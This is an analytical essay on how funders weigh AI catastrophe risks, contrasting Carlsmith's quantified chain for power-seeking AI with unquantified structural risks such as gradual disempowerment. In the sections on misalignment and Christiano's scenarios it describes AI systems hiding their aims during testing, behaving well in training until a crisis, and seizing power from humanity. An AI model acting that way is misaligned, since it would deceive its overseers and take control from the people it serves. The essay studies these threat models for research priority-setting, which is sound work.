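# Legibility bias and unquantified risk in setting priorities among AI catastrophes

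## Arguments for AI catastrophe with and without a chain of probabilities

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could harm humanity in several ways, and researchers disagree about which deserve the most attention. The worst possibilities are called existential catastrophes, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors with no say in what happens next. Foundations, governments and AI companies spend money on preventing such outcomes. None can pay for everything, so they have to set priorities by deciding which risk gets the next grant, researcher or rule.

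Suppose a foundation has money for one more project. One applicant wants to study AI systems that might take power from people. She can cite a published estimate of about 5%, reached by splitting the danger into six steps and assigning a probability to each. Another applicant wants to study how competition between companies and between states might push people out of the decisions that govern their lives. He can describe the process in detail but has no comparable figure. If the foundation turns him down, the estimate may have helped it make a sound decision, or it may have favoured the danger that was easier to quantify.

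Legibility bias means giving a risk more or less weight than the evidence warrants because of how easily people can understand, check and compare it. But an argument may also lack a probability estimate because nobody can say precisely what it predicts, and then a funder has good reason to count that against it. Telling bias from a justified response to a vague argument requires some familiarity with the arguments. A probability chain is an argument split into premises, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall estimate. An unquantified risk is one with no widely accepted probability estimate, though individuals may have offered guesses.

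### Misalignment and Carlsmith's six premises

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The best-known probability chain about it comes from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He starts from the claim that a capable system with the wrong aim would differ from other dangerous technology. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. A system that plans ahead might work against the people trying to correct it, because power, such as money, computing resources or influence over people, would help it achieve whatever aim it has.

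The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people. Carlsmith set the horizon at 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

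| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Futures remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
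| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The right-hand column applies the chain to 1,000 imagined futures. APS systems become feasible in 650 of these. Strong incentives to build such systems exist in 80% of those 650, which leaves 520, and the remaining steps reduce the number to 51. The product 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%.

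He explains each figure briefly. His 65% for feasibility is based on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report and invites readers to replace. Most of his doubt about the incentives comes from the possibility that collections of specialized systems, with no overall plan or strategic awareness, could do the work instead.

Carlsmith has the most trouble with the third premise. He is uncertain how hard it will be to remove dangerous tendencies from a system, and why anyone would deploy a system that still had them. The system might hide its aims during testing, although he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour and expects developers to be watching for it. Its owners might also see a profit and overrate their ability to control it, or they might know the danger and deploy it anyway because a competitor would.

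On the fourth premise, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, so damage would reach a trillion dollars only if people had not responded to them adequately. His figure for the fifth premise falls back to 40% because even that much damage, which he equates to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from disempowering everybody. He says he has not thought very much about the sixth.

Setting the argument out like this is useful because a critic can say which step they disagree with. Someone who accepts every figure except the third gets a total of about 1.3% if they put that one at 10%, and about 10% if they put it at 80%. Two people who differ in this way can see that they disagree about how hard it is to build a system that does not seek power, and that they don't need to debate the 2070 estimate, which they both accept.

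In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note does not give new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which of them changed. None of them had to change much, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith describes all these numbers as subjective and unstable.

Carlsmith's estimates of 5% and, later, 10% cover one family of scenarios, those in which misaligned AI systems seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for futures in which AI systems seek power without satisfying all six premises, but he adds nothing for other kinds of catastrophe, such as those in which AI puts power in the hands of the wrong people.

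### Three accounts of structural risk

Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. A company may shorten its safety tests because a rival did, and the rival may have had the same reason, even if no one at either firm was careless or wished harm.

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives an early account of how AI might cause this kind of gradual catastrophe. He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Police can count reported crimes, but it is much harder for them to know how many crimes they have prevented. A campaign can test which message wins a voter over, but no series of quick experiments will show whether it helped the voter choose well. Because machine learning works by trial and error on an enormous scale, it can already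 pursue easily measured goals better than the others, and Christiano expects the gap to widen.

In Christiano's scenario, people keep using measurable proxies for what they care about, and the two gradually diverge. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel secure by suppressing complaints. For a while people can notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and they hand the work to systems that learn by trial and error to meet another measurable target. Meanwhile many people are getting richer, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things are going well. A state that tries to slow the process falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone recognizes that humans have lost control.

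The other half of his post is closer to Carlsmith's argument. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because behaving well in training is a good way to obtain influence. They would be useful and inoffensive until some crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, made it safe for them to stop. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce such systems. In a reply to comments on the post, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

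In the same exchange, Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that readers had come away with a picture of humanity drifting into irrelevance, when the story's end point was AI control of military force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. Shulman also doubted that the slow middle period would last. He thought that if people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to repair the damage, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. This disagreement matters because the case for treating gradual loss of control as a separate problem is weaker if the gradual part is brief.

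Christiano described what happens if alignment fails. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, shifted the emphasis from individual AI systems to the interactions between them. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that arises from the interaction of many AI systems and organizations, none of which intends it. Critch illustrates this with a story about what he calls the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

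In the story, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that do not use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The most automated firms can deal with one another faster than with anyone else, and they gradually form a self-contained economy of mines, factories and builders that needs no human input. People receive large amounts of cheap goods, which makes it hard to take the companies to court, because competition cases depend on whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone understands that the companies are not serving human interests, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down, and industry slowly uses up the farmland, water and air that humans need and machines do not.

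Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. Software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate themselves, whereas in the earlier version companies had abandoned them for digital currencies. He argues that the outcome depends on the pressure to produce more, and hardly at all on who takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert says that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the result better than the choices of particular firms do.

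Critch connects this with the idea of structural risk, which he credits to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. In his example, two hostile countries have each set up an automatic system to retaliate against an attack with overwhelming force. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everybody. The malfunction was an accident that better engineering would have made less likely, but it led to war because the countries' relationship was one of mutual threat.

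The most developed structural argument so far is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means of control, but the paper suggests that the dependence on human work and thought may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

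Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people will lose those wages and, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, much of the influence that came with them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens, as a partial preview. The need for living human communities to carry them has also limited harmful ideologies. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit would weaken.

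Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on each of these institutions to keep the others in check may simply move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies enriched by automation can spend money to shape law and public opinion. This could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions and none plots against anyone. People might remain comfortable and lose only their relative influence, or they might end up unable to afford land, energy and food.

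### Comparing the two forms of argument

Kulveit and colleagues, like Carlsmith, organize their case as six claims. Carlsmith's premises describe conditions that either hold or do not by 2070, some with a rough threshold such as a trillion dollars of damage, while theirs describe tendencies. For example, if institutions rely less on human labour and thought, people will have less influence over them. To the extent that institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively. One of the six claims is that failure in one institution aggravates failure in the others, so the claims are not separate conditions to be met in turn. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial, but they assign no probability to any claim and give no combined estimate. Christiano and Critch assign no probabilities to their stories either, and when a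 process can reach the same end by many routes, it is not obvious which event should be given a probability.

The two kinds of argument differ in form, but the dangers they describe overlap. Carlsmith cites Christiano's post among earlier statements of the worry about misaligned AI, and competition between developers is one of his reasons for thinking that somebody would deploy a dangerous system. A funder therefore cannot simply add a structural risk to Carlsmith's 5%, because that would count the overlap twice. His estimate also excludes disempowerment that happens without misaligned power-seeking, but this does not mean he gives it a probability of zero.

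Some work may reduce both kinds of risk, and if all of it did, the choice between them would matter much less. But Critch distinguishes giving AI systems the right preferences from easing the competitive pressure they operate under, and thinks both are arguably necessary. Kulveit and colleagues hold that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. If they are right, a foundation that spends its last grant on misalignment leaves much of the risk of gradual disempowerment unaddressed.

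## What makes a risk legible to those who set priorities

A foundation might choose a misalignment project over others because its staff understand misalignment better than other dangers, because they have a probability for it, or because they can measure whether it is growing. People call a risk "legible" for any of these reasons. The word covers at least five properties, and a risk can have some without the others.

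### Five senses of "legible"

In the simplest sense, a risk is legible when decision-makers understand it well enough to explain how it would cause harm. This depends on the audience as well as the risk. A finance minister may immediately understand the danger of a bank run but struggle to understand that of a flaw in encryption software.

A risk may also be legible because someone can tell it as a concrete sequence of events, as Critch does with the production web. But he reaches the same outcome by other routes, so a reader who finds one version implausible has learned little about the danger as a whole.

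Splitting a risk into premises gives people separate claims to accept or reject. Carlsmith put a probability on each of his premises, but the method doesn't require numbers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) deliberately give no probabilities when they divide permanent disempowerment into three steps: people hand important authority to AI, lose meaningful control over their future, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own argument, because people who delegate a decision may still be able to reverse the arrangement.

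A probability is well founded if it rests on more than the opinion of the person offering it, usually a record of similar cases or a calculation from a mechanism that people understand. Subjective probabilities may also be useful, but assigning 5% to a premise does not make the figure well founded.

The remaining property is a measurable indicator, a quantity people can track that should change as the danger grows. An indicator is different from a probability, just as a thermometer can show that a patient's fever is rising without showing the chance that the patient will die.

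A risk can have some of these properties without the others. Heads of government understand nuclear war, and people have written out how it might unfold hour by hour, yet experts do not agree on its probability. Conversely, an insurer may have an excellent figure for how often a certain valve fails without anyone on its board understanding what the valve does.

### Asteroids, AI takeover and gradual disempowerment

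| | Asteroid impact | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers understand it | Yes | Some do | Some do |
| Concrete sequence | Yes | Yes | Several, none agreed |
| Separate premises | Yes | Yes | Claims about tendencies, but no agreed chain |
| Well-founded probability | Yes, for the impact itself | No, only subjective ones | No |
| Measurable indicator | Yes | Partly, through tests of AI systems | Several proposals, with unknown danger levels |

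Asteroid impact has all five properties. Almost anyone can understand that a large enough rock would do terrible damage. The premises are easy to list: a large asteroid is on course for Earth, people fail to find it in time or to deflect it, and the effects spread around the world. Astronomers can estimate how often impacts happen from craters and from counts of asteroids. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers can also track known asteroids and estimate how many large ones they have yet to find.

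Even so, the well-founded figure covers only the impact. Whether the survivors could rebuild is largely a matter of judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that a global catastrophe does not by itself imply extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances.

AI takeover can be described as a sequence of steps, and Carlsmith's version of the argument has six premises. The probabilities are subjective because we have no record of earlier civilizations that built AI systems capable of takeover. Developers can test AI systems for autonomy, misalignment and dangerous abilities, and a worse result might be a reason for concern, but there is no accepted way to convert a test score into a probability of takeover.

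Gradual disempowerment has a mechanism and many possible indicators. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of gross domestic product separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. For politics, they propose measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

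Such figures could show that something is changing without showing how dangerous the change is. Kulveit and colleagues write that it remains unclear where the tipping points lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. If a company's managers take more advice from AI, for example, the AI might be helping them or displacing them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a single Cultural Human Influence Index. It combines the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created, the share of distribution decisions that people made, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-produced culture is. Each country would set its own weights, which add up to 1. Suppose a country scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 on the four parts. With equal weights, its index is 0.70. If it instead gives distribution decisions a weight of 0.7 and each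 of the others 0.1, the index falls to 0.52, even though its culture hasn't changed. The index might still show a trend within one country if the weights stay the same.

An indicator also needs a clear definition of what it indicates. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within the narrower field of military AI. The steps that Sienicki and Sienicki set out help define it by requiring the loss of control to be permanent, but permanence is hard to observe while there is still time to act.

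### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between measurable uncertainty, which he called "risk", and the unmeasurable kind, for which he kept the word "uncertainty". In his terms, an "unquantified risk" would be a contradiction.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight describes two ways to measure a probability. One is to calculate it in advance, as with a perfect die, which has a one in six chance of landing on any face. The other is to count past cases. A champagne producer does not know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant proportion of them do, so he can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Fire insurance works the same way by pooling many buildings. Knight uses "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can form a group of similar cases, usually because the situation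 is close to unique. By this standard, asteroid impacts are measurable but AI takeover and gradual disempowerment are not, even though Carlsmith gives a 5% estimate for takeover.

Knight's reasoning does not give funders a reason to prioritize measurable dangers. He held that when someone faces a single case on its own merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person forms an opinion, thinks of it as odds and acts on it. Grouping helps when there are many cases, because losses in some offset gains in others. Knight thought that a sensible person would hardly ever treat a case as completely isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life was at stake. An existential catastrophe is that kind of case for humanity, because it could not make up the loss later. The lack of a well-founded probability is not a reason to treat a danger as zero, though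 having one is still useful because it is more likely to be right and other people can check it.

More recent work uses the term deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it to situations in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes.

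People who accept Carlsmith's premises as the right way to describe AI takeover may disagree only about the probabilities. Disagreements about gradual disempowerment often start with how society works. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but omit feedback that would hold it back, such as organized opposition. If he is right, their model needs to include that feedback too. Asking him and Kulveit for percentages would not settle the disagreement, because they would be estimating the outcomes of different processes.

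People may also disagree about how bad an outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues regard a future in which people remain comfortable but can no longer direct the economy as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might not call it a catastrophe. They could then assign very different probabilities to "catastrophe" even if they expected the same future.

### The streetlight effect

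The streetlight effect means searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is most likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has accused much of his field of searching this way.

Looking under the light is sometimes sensible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the streetlight and an 80% chance that they are in the dark park. An hour's search would find them 90% of the time if they were under the light, but only 5% of the time if they were in the park. The first hour under the light therefore has an 18% chance of success, compared with 4% in the park. If that search fails, a second hour there has only about a 2% chance, while an hour in the park has about 5%, so the man should move. Similarly,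 a foundation could be right to give its early grants to the problem that is easier to study, but could be making a mistake if it continues after the easy work has run out.

Measurable indicators can attract research. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of language models, which can be observed. It connects these signs to gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. On this argument, if the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture may drift away from those values. The observations can show what happens between a person and an AI system, but they can't show whether such teams would prevail or whether society would correct the drift.

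### Wei Dai's argument about problems that leaders do not understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, gave "legible" a narrower meaning in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He grants that legibility is a spectrum and uses two categories for simplicity. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the notes to a podcast interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as important issues that almost nobody has noticed. This is a stricter definition of illegibility, because a problem can be obscure to leaders even if many researchers know about it.

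Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand appears to be unsolved. They may well go ahead despite a problem they do not understand. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings the release forward. Researchers then have less time for the illegible problems, which are still unsolved when people start using the system. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

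Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as researchers stop it from helping people make biological weapons, which will take two years. The system also has a subtler fault that the company does not understand and that will take three years to fix. If extra researchers solve the weapons problem in one year, the company releases the system a year sooner, and people live with the subtler fault for two years instead of one.

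Working on the subtler fault does not have this drawback. If researchers can make the company understand it, the company will wait until they have fixed it, so Dai considers making an illegible problem highly legible almost as good as solving it. Work on a problem can therefore go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it while other problems remain obscure, and Dai advises organizations to change direction when this happens.

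#### Would leaders wait?

Several commenters on the post doubted the assumption about leaders. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. Another expected that competition would make companies deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems.

Dai answered this kind of objection by applying his argument to problems that are likely to hold up a release, rather than to "legible" problems. His candidates include helping with terrorism, expressing a desire to cause human extinction and, at xAI, "wokeness". The argument still works, but it covers fewer cases. If the company in the example would release its system after one year whatever happened, solving the weapons problem by then removes a real danger without bringing the release forward. Anyone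 who uses Dai's argument against a particular project has to show that the problem it addresses delays releases.

This matters particularly for structural risk. In Critch's story, a manager who fully understood the danger would still face pressure from rivals to automate. Making that risk legible to each firm would be much less useful than solving it, although it might help the firms or their governments agree on limits.

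#### Is legible work a route to the rest?

Dai says he had the idea while wondering why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter replied that Anthropic would not delay a system because of weaknesses in its model spec, a document describing how its AI should behave, so without Carlsmith's work the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The same commenter argued that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then test solutions on real systems. Dai's comparison of legible and illegible problems assumed they were equally tractable, so it will often be misleading if legibility itself makes a problem more tractable.

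Dai had anticipated a related argument, which he attributes to Christiano. In this argument, researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as making today's models follow their users' intentions, to learn how to solve a less legible one, such as controlling systems too capable for people to supervise. Dai questions how promising that route is and asks whether still less legible problems might be safer and more valuable to work on. His answer is a reason to consider those problems, but it does not show that researchers can skip the legible one.

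Another commenter distrusted any argument that we shouldn't do something good because other people will respond badly. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if somebody fails to secure it or deploys it too early. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts that case, but it will not persuade someone who rejects both arguments.

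#### What are the illegible problems?

The post contained no examples of illegible problems, and commenters repeatedly asked for some. One suspected that many neglected problems had "been neglected for good reason" and worried that the post might draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai explained that an example would probably distract people, because if a problem is illegible to most readers, they will either fail to understand it or decide it is not real.

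He may be right about how readers would react, but his explanation makes the claim hard to test. People also dismiss problems that really are unimportant, so their dismissal can't be used to tell those problems from important but illegible ones. Another commenter raised a practical version of this difficulty, asking how anyone can tell which people working on illegible problems are making progress and which are wasting their time.

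A few days later Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Many of its entries are philosophical. He worries that people's moral beliefs often come from competition for status, and that power granted by AI might corrupt human values. Other entries are closer to structural risk, such as the possibility that very capable AI might make large organizations easier to coordinate, which would favour larger organizations and concentrate resources and power. Dai says that some of the problems have become more legible over the years. The list answers the request for examples, but the importance of each problem still has to be argued separately.

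Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining all these problems to decision-makers. He suggested that it may be more effective to convince them that there are probably important problems they cannot see, so that they do not treat progress on the visible ones as permission to go ahead. A leader could accept this without understanding any particular illegible problem, but it would not help that leader choose among them.

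### Understanding a risk and having a number for it

Dai's claim is about what leaders understand, whether or not anyone has estimated a probability. A company can hold back a model that explains how to make a biological weapon without agreeing on how likely an attack is. AI takeover has the best-known chain of probability estimates in the field, yet Dai thinks it is not very legible to the public or to policymakers. He criticizes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has turned to public outreach, for focusing too much on takeover because the danger is so clear to the institute itself.

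The danger of gradual disempowerment is also clear to some people and not to others. One commenter on Dai's post called it an illegible problem. Another replied that some readers of Kulveit and colleagues found the danger obvious, while others thought it would disappear if researchers solved alignment. These readers all read the same argument, which had no numbers, so the missing probability cannot explain their different reactions.

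Showing that missing probabilities cause neglect would require evidence that funders or officials give a risk less attention than they otherwise would because it has no number. Dai connects legibility with neglect, but he attributes the neglect to obscurity, since he expects problems that leaders find obscure to be obscure to researchers and funders too. Clearer writing might fix that. But if the obstacle is a ranking procedure that requires a probability, even a perfectly clear account of gradual disempowerment will not provide one.

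## The case that structural risk is underweighted because it has no number

Anyone who thinks that funders neglect structural risk because it has no number has to defend four premises:

1. Structural risks lack numbers because of the form of the arguments for them, whatever the size of the risks.
2. People who set priorities favour risks that come with a number or a clear chain of steps.
3. Structural risk therefore gets less attention than it merits.
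4. The risk is large enough for this shortfall to matter.

No single author defends all four premises, so this argument is a reconstruction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports part of the first by warning that methods from the insurance industry can miss risks that interact or that arise from hard-to-quantify systemic factors. Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk and solar geoengineering, asserts the second about effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason. In his talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, he also says that effective altruists unfairly neglect complex risks, which is a version of the third. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give gradual routes to catastrophe as much attention as sudden ones. Kulveit and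 colleagues assert the fourth premise when they call the risk of gradual disempowerment substantial.

Futerman comes closest to blaming the neglect on missing numbers, because he thinks a preference for forecasts and simple models leads people away from complex risks. The others mostly blame things like an interest in sudden events or the way researchers divide up their subject. These writers support the "therefore" in the third premise less than any other part of the argument.

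### A loop through jobs, taxes and politics

Kulveit and colleagues describe how changes in the economy, the state and culture could reinforce one another. In one such loop, AI displaces workers, and the government then gets less of its revenue from workers and more from AI companies. Because it depends less on the public, it pays less attention to what people want. Many of them want to keep their jobs, so the government also does less to slow automation, and AI displaces workers faster.

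There is some evidence for the start of the loop. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), displacement has mostly corrected itself in the past, because new kinds of work replaced the old. Whether this will happen again is an open question. The paper cites research that found displacement has intensified over the past four decades, while new work has not always kept pace. It also reports that over 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in more than half the cases. That share is probably less informative than it looks, because a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

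The effect on taxes is more direct. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a company that replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that worker. This tax generally funds programmes such as retirement and healthcare, so the money for supporting workers falls just as more of them need support. A government could make up the loss by taxing profits or companies' use of AI, but that would complete the second step of the loop, because the government would then depend on revenue from AI.

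It is harder to show that governments listen less to people they do not tax. Kulveit and colleagues rely on a comparison with rentier states. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries where many citizens receive subsidies or have government jobs. They are better examples of countries where people live comfortably but have little say in what the state does.

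Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with most of Kulveit's argument but doubts that taxation is crucial. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he suggests that ordinary people have leverage mainly because they can strike, rebel or stop doing work that the system needs. If he is right, the loop still runs, but it depends on this leverage rather than on taxation.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a related loop in which displaced workers spend less, which squeezes companies' profits and pushes them to adopt AI faster. New tasks for people counteract this, and absorb all the displacement if they appear quickly enough. But if AI grows faster than a critical rate in the model, labour's share of income falls to zero within a finite time unless the government intervenes. This loop runs through consumer spending rather than politics, but it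 shows that economists can describe such a process precisely.

A made-up example shows how much the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI displaces 2% of today's jobs this year, after allowing for new ones. If each year's losses are 10% smaller than the last, 5.4% of the jobs are gone after three years. If each year's losses are 10% larger, the figure is 6.6%. This difference would be easy to miss in employment statistics. Yet the shrinking losses never add up to more than 20% of jobs, while the growing ones eliminate every job within 19 years.

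### Why no single conditional probability captures the loop

Carlsmith's steps also depend on each other, which is not a problem in itself, but his chain runs in one direction. In the loop, displacement is both the start and the result. The probability that the state relies less on taxpayers, given that AI displaces workers, depends on how many workers AI displaces, which depends on how many times the loop has already gone round.

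An analyst could address this by dating each step: displacement in 2030, tax revenue in 2031, policy in 2032, displacement again in 2033. Covering twenty years this way would take about twenty linked estimates, most of them about how much something changes rather than whether it happens. A simulation would then make more sense, but people may not have the inputs it needs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reproduces a widely reported warning of 10–20% unemployment only if new tasks fail to appear as fast as old ones vanish. The result is most sensitive to how quickly displacement turns into joblessness, which is also the input with the least evidence. The paper therefore treats the 10–20% as a range rather than a forecast. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues more broadly that current methods cannot handle the number of variables and interactions in AI risk.

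A probability also needs a defined event, and different definitions can give very different figures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one does during a year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, at least one harmful interaction is almost certain among ten million. In the loop, citizens don't lose their influence on any particular day. Carlsmith could use a trillion dollars of damage as a marker, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for lost influence.

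The outcome is also a matter of degree. One person might think there is a 60% chance that citizens lose a quarter of their influence over policy, a 20% chance that they lose half and a 3% chance that they lose nearly all of it. Any of these could be reported as "the probability of gradual disempowerment". Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future by its biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency, and say the three need not share a scale. So a future could score well on survival and very badly on agency, with no obvious way to combine the two scores.

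Finally, many routes could lead to the same outcome. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials use judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace people in these roles too, which might happen even if most other workers kept their jobs. If there were ten separate routes with a 1% chance each, the total probability could be as high as 10%. But if every route requires AI that can outperform people at nearly everything, doubt about that one condition lowers the probability of every route.

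Some writers go further and say that "structural risk" cannot have a probability. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, though people can still ask how much competition contributes to a particular danger, or how far better incentives would reduce it. If the post is right, it also makes no sense to say that structural risk as a whole gets too little attention, and that claim has to be made about something more specific, such as gradual disempowerment.

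### A coarse chain

An obvious objection is that a forecaster could ignore how the loop works and ask only where it ends up. Sienicki and Sienicki already treat gradual, permanent disempowerment as a separate branch of the possible outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps simple causal pathways to harm for several kinds of AI catastrophe. A chain for gradual disempowerment might look like this, with invented figures for a sceptic and for someone who is worried:

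| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Sceptic | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and no misaligned system has taken power | 50% | 80% |
| 2. Companies and governments come to need people for very little | 50% | 80% |
| 3. People lose most of their influence over the economy and the state | 20% | 70% |
| 4. They cannot get it back | 20% | 60% |
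| 5. This is an existential catastrophe | 50% | 80% |
| Product | 0.5% | 22% |

The chain deals with the difficulties by choosing a threshold and a date. It doesn't model the feedback, so the forecaster has to imagine it without help when estimating the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith's chain has a similar gap, because his fifth premise covers everything that might happen between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of nearly everyone. People who find his chain useful can't reject this one just because it leaves out the dynamics.

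The two products differ by a factor of more than forty, mostly because the sceptic and the worried person disagree about whether people would keep or recover their influence. *Dark Speculation* (2025) accepts that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can specify the possible outcomes, but still proposes that analysts alternate between writing scenarios and estimating the probability and cost of each.

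So the first premise is too strong if it means that the form of a structural argument rules out a number. The form does make a number harder to defend and agree on. Structural risk may also have fewer estimates partly because fewer people have tried to make them.

### Accidents, misuse and what comes before them

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that analysts overlooked structural causes by sorting AI risks into misuse by a malicious person and accidents in a faulty system. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Their historical example is Europe's railways in 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and this contributed to the outbreak of the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody had to misuse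 them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

AI might similarly make war more likely. If it helps one country track another's missile submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and may escalate in a crisis before that happens. The resulting war could be fought entirely with weapons that don't use AI, so an investigator looking for an AI accident or misuse would find neither.

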